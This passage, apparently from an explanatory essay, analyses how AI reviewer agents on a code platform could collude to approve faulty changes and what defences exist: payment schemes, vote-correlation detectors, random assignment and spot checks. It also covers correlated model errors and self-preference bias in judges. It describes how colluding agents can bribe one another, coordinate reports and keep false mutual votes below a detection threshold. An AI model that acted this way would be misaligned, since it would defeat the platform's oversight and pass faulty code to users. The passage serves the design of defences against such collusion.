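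On a code platform with similar payments, four reviewers would earn more by submitting three approvals and a token rejection than by reporting honestly, and those reports could be enough to get A's faulty change accepted. Jurca and Faltings show that if unanimous reports were instead paid ε, the fourth agent would prefer to join the others, and everyone would earn almost nothing. But the other three could easily pay the fourth to keep disagreeing.

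The protection disappears if reviewers can talk after examining the work but before reporting. Suppose B learns that exactly two of the other three will approve. The payments for B's approval and rejection are then fixed, so whichever verdict pays more does so whether or not B saw a fault. No payment based only on the reports can make honesty strictly better in both cases. A platform therefore has to prevent reviewers from learning one another's verdicts, which is difficult if they can communicate outside it.

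Bribes also raise the platform's cost. Suppose A offers $5 to each of three colluders that share their gains. To be sure of outweighing the total bribe of $15, the platform would have to multiply the payments by 15, which raises the average cost per report from $4.95 to about $74.

The platform must also know the probabilities that determine the payments, and the proofs consider only strategies that don't involve chance. These requirements are demanding, but the results still show what a platform gains by comparing several reports and preventing colluders from sharing money.

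### Detecting collusion from votes

A platform can also look for agents that support each other unusually often. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe a network in which AI agents answer questions and rank one another's answers. For each pair, the system calculates

c = (times agent i ranked agent j in the top half) / (rounds both took part in).

If the rankings were random, c would average e = N/(2(N − 1)) with N agents. The system multiplies j's weight in relation to i by

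exp(−λ × max(0, c − 1.2e)),

where λ is typically between 10 and 20. With 35 agents, the expected value is 0.515 and the penalty starts at 0.618.

This rule can severely penalise honest agreement. Suppose j gives excellent answers and an honest evaluator ranks it in the top half 90% of the time. The weight then falls by 94% with λ = 10 and by 99.6% with λ = 20. Honest evaluators will all support a good agent more often than chance, so the rule may penalise the network's most useful agents.

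Colluders can also stay below the threshold. Two weak agents that deserve a place in the top half in 20 of 100 rounds can falsely support each other in 41 more without penalty. They can save these lies for the rounds with the most valuable rewards.

It would be better to compare B's rankings of j with other evaluators' rankings of j. If everyone puts j in the top half 90% of the time, it isn't suspicious for B to do so. If B does it 95% of the time and others do it 20% of the time, the platform has good reason to investigate. This comparison would still fail if colluders made up most of j's evaluators.

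In simulations by Larin and colleagues, attacks with several identities were unprofitable when λ was above 10 and entry tests were expensive enough. But their revenue formula multiplies rewards by exp(−λc) without subtracting the threshold. With λ = 10, even random support would cut the reward by more than 99% for each partner. If the simulations used this formula, they don't show that the actual rule would deter colluders while sparing honest agents.

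### Matching reports without an agreement

Two agents may agree unusually often simply because they run on the same model. If B and C share a model that overlooks a certain fault, both will honestly approve a change that contains it. The agents in Larin and colleagues' main test used only three models.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the probability that two evaluators both accept a false claim as

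p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each evaluator accepts it, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. On the code platform, each reviewer approves a faulty change with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, both approve 4% of faulty changes. With a correlation of 0.36, the figure is 9.8%.

Shared errors also raise the payments for agreement. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, honest reviewers whose errors are independent earn 0.206 credits each on average. If their errors are correlated at 0.36 on both sound and faulty changes, they earn 0.286. Two copies of a model that always make the same mistakes earn 0.428, although the second report adds no information. The scheme therefore gives owners a reason to choose whichever model other reviewers use, even if a less common model would catch different faults.

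Several studies suggest that such errors are common:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection did so on 99.9% of such questions. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.
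- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of this comes from events that would surprise any forecaster, but the usual figure for human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of nine models from seven families provides. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

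k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide 2.18 effective votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some errors may reflect reasonable disagreement. But the panel also provided only about two effective votes in a separate test, where it chose the better of two answers.

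Using a language model to predict reviews doesn't fully solve the problem. In Qiu and colleagues' tests with a large expert, deceptive participants outscored honest ones once half the group was deceptive. With a much smaller expert, a deceptive participant would have scored higher on average by becoming honest, even if the others didn't and three of the four participants had been deceptive. The second result is encouraging, but the deceivers were following the same instructions and had not agreed on their false answers. Real colluders could coordinate their wording to make each other's reviews easier to predict.

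### Models that favour their own work

Sharing a model with the author can also make a reviewer too generous. Researchers call a model's tendency to favour its own output "self-preference". It is difficult to measure because a model that rates its own answers highly may be right that they are better.

Researchers have tried in different ways to separate a model's bias towards its own answers from the quality of those answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with reference judgments of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether a judge prefers its own wrong answer more often than it prefers a similar model's wrong answer. It makes this comparison because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the correct solution, even if it doesn't favour itself. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias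 of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers of equal quality and allows for models that are biased against their own work.

Self-preference bias can appear when models judge code. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures the bias with a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour their own output. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for code that the judge recognised as its own. It was still 1.48 when the study compared only the outputs that were most predictable to each judge, so familiar wording didn't fully explain the bias.

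Labels can also bias judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on selections rather than written text, so that they couldn't recognise an author's style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Among selections of equal quality, they gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. Margalit and colleagues also found that visible identities affected peer scores.

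Hiding the author's name should therefore help, but a reviewer may still recognise its own coding style. The platform should also avoid assigning reviewers from the author's model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour related models and even unrelated ones that behave similarly, so choosing a reviewer from a different family doesn't guarantee impartiality.

### Choosing reviewers

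Pairing reviewers from different model families has had little measured benefit in reducing shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both members of a pair accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

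In the code example, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower the share of faulty changes that both reviewers approve from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each reviewer's chance of approving a faulty change from 20% to 15% would lower that share to 6.8%. A platform should therefore not replace an accurate reviewer with a weaker one just to get a different model.

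Random assignment works better against deliberate agreements. If five of 100 agents collude and one of them submits a change, a platform that chooses two reviewers at random from the other 99 will pick two colluders only about once in 800 changes. The protection grows with the number of agents, but Li and colleagues conclude that letting reviewers bid for papers defeats it, because colluders can then ask for each other's work. An agent could still bribe the reviewers after the assignment, so the platform should also keep their names secret.

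Random assignment doesn't prevent shared errors if most agents use the same model. If 60% of reviewers run on one model, two reviewers chosen at random will both use it about 36% of the time.

### Spot checks against ground truth

Spot checks can discourage collusion because B and C can't change a later test's result by agreeing on their reports. For example, the platform could thoroughly check a random share of changes, including rejected ones, and take 100 credits from a reviewer whenever a check proves its verdict wrong.

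After B sees a fault, the change really is faulty with probability 0.774. A false approval is therefore wrong 77.4% of the time, and an honest rejection is wrong 22.6% of the time. If the platform checks a share s of changes, approving costs B an extra 100 × s × (0.774 − 0.226) = 54.8s credits on average. The table subtracts this cost from B's gain from colluding:

| Share of changes checked | Gain without a side payment | Gain if A pays 5 credits |
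|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 10% | −0.2 | 4.8 |
| 20% | −5.7 | −0.7 |

Checking 10% of changes removes the gain from the agreement itself, but does not remove the gain if A also pays a bribe. Instead of doubling the number of checks, the platform could double the penalty, as long as the reviewers have enough money at stake. But honest reviewers are wrong about 13% of the time, so at a check rate of 20% they would lose an average of 2.6 credits per review, and the platform would need to raise their pay to cover this.

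Without penalties, the platform would need to check far more reports, which it could do by scoring B against a trusted reviewer instead of C. Under Miller and colleagues' scheme, it would have to do this for about 45% of reports to remove the gain from colluding, even if no one offered a bribe.

The platform could use voting patterns to decide where to check. It could flag pairs that agree unusually often and check half of their changes, but only 3% of everyone else's, instead of reducing the flagged pairs' weight. If flagged pairs were responsible for 5% of changes, the platform would check about 5% of all changes. Flagged colluders would lose about 17 credits per false approval, even after counting A's bribe. Honest pairs would keep their influence, though they would need extra pay to cover penalties for honest mistakes.

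The platform should also explain each penalty. In Cahyono's experiment, an unexplained penalty had no significant effect, while an audit message sharply reduced collusion in one of the three models. The checks must not depend on a model that misses the same errors as the reviewers, or they would confirm the shared mistakes. Running the program and collecting failure reports from users would provide more independent evidence.
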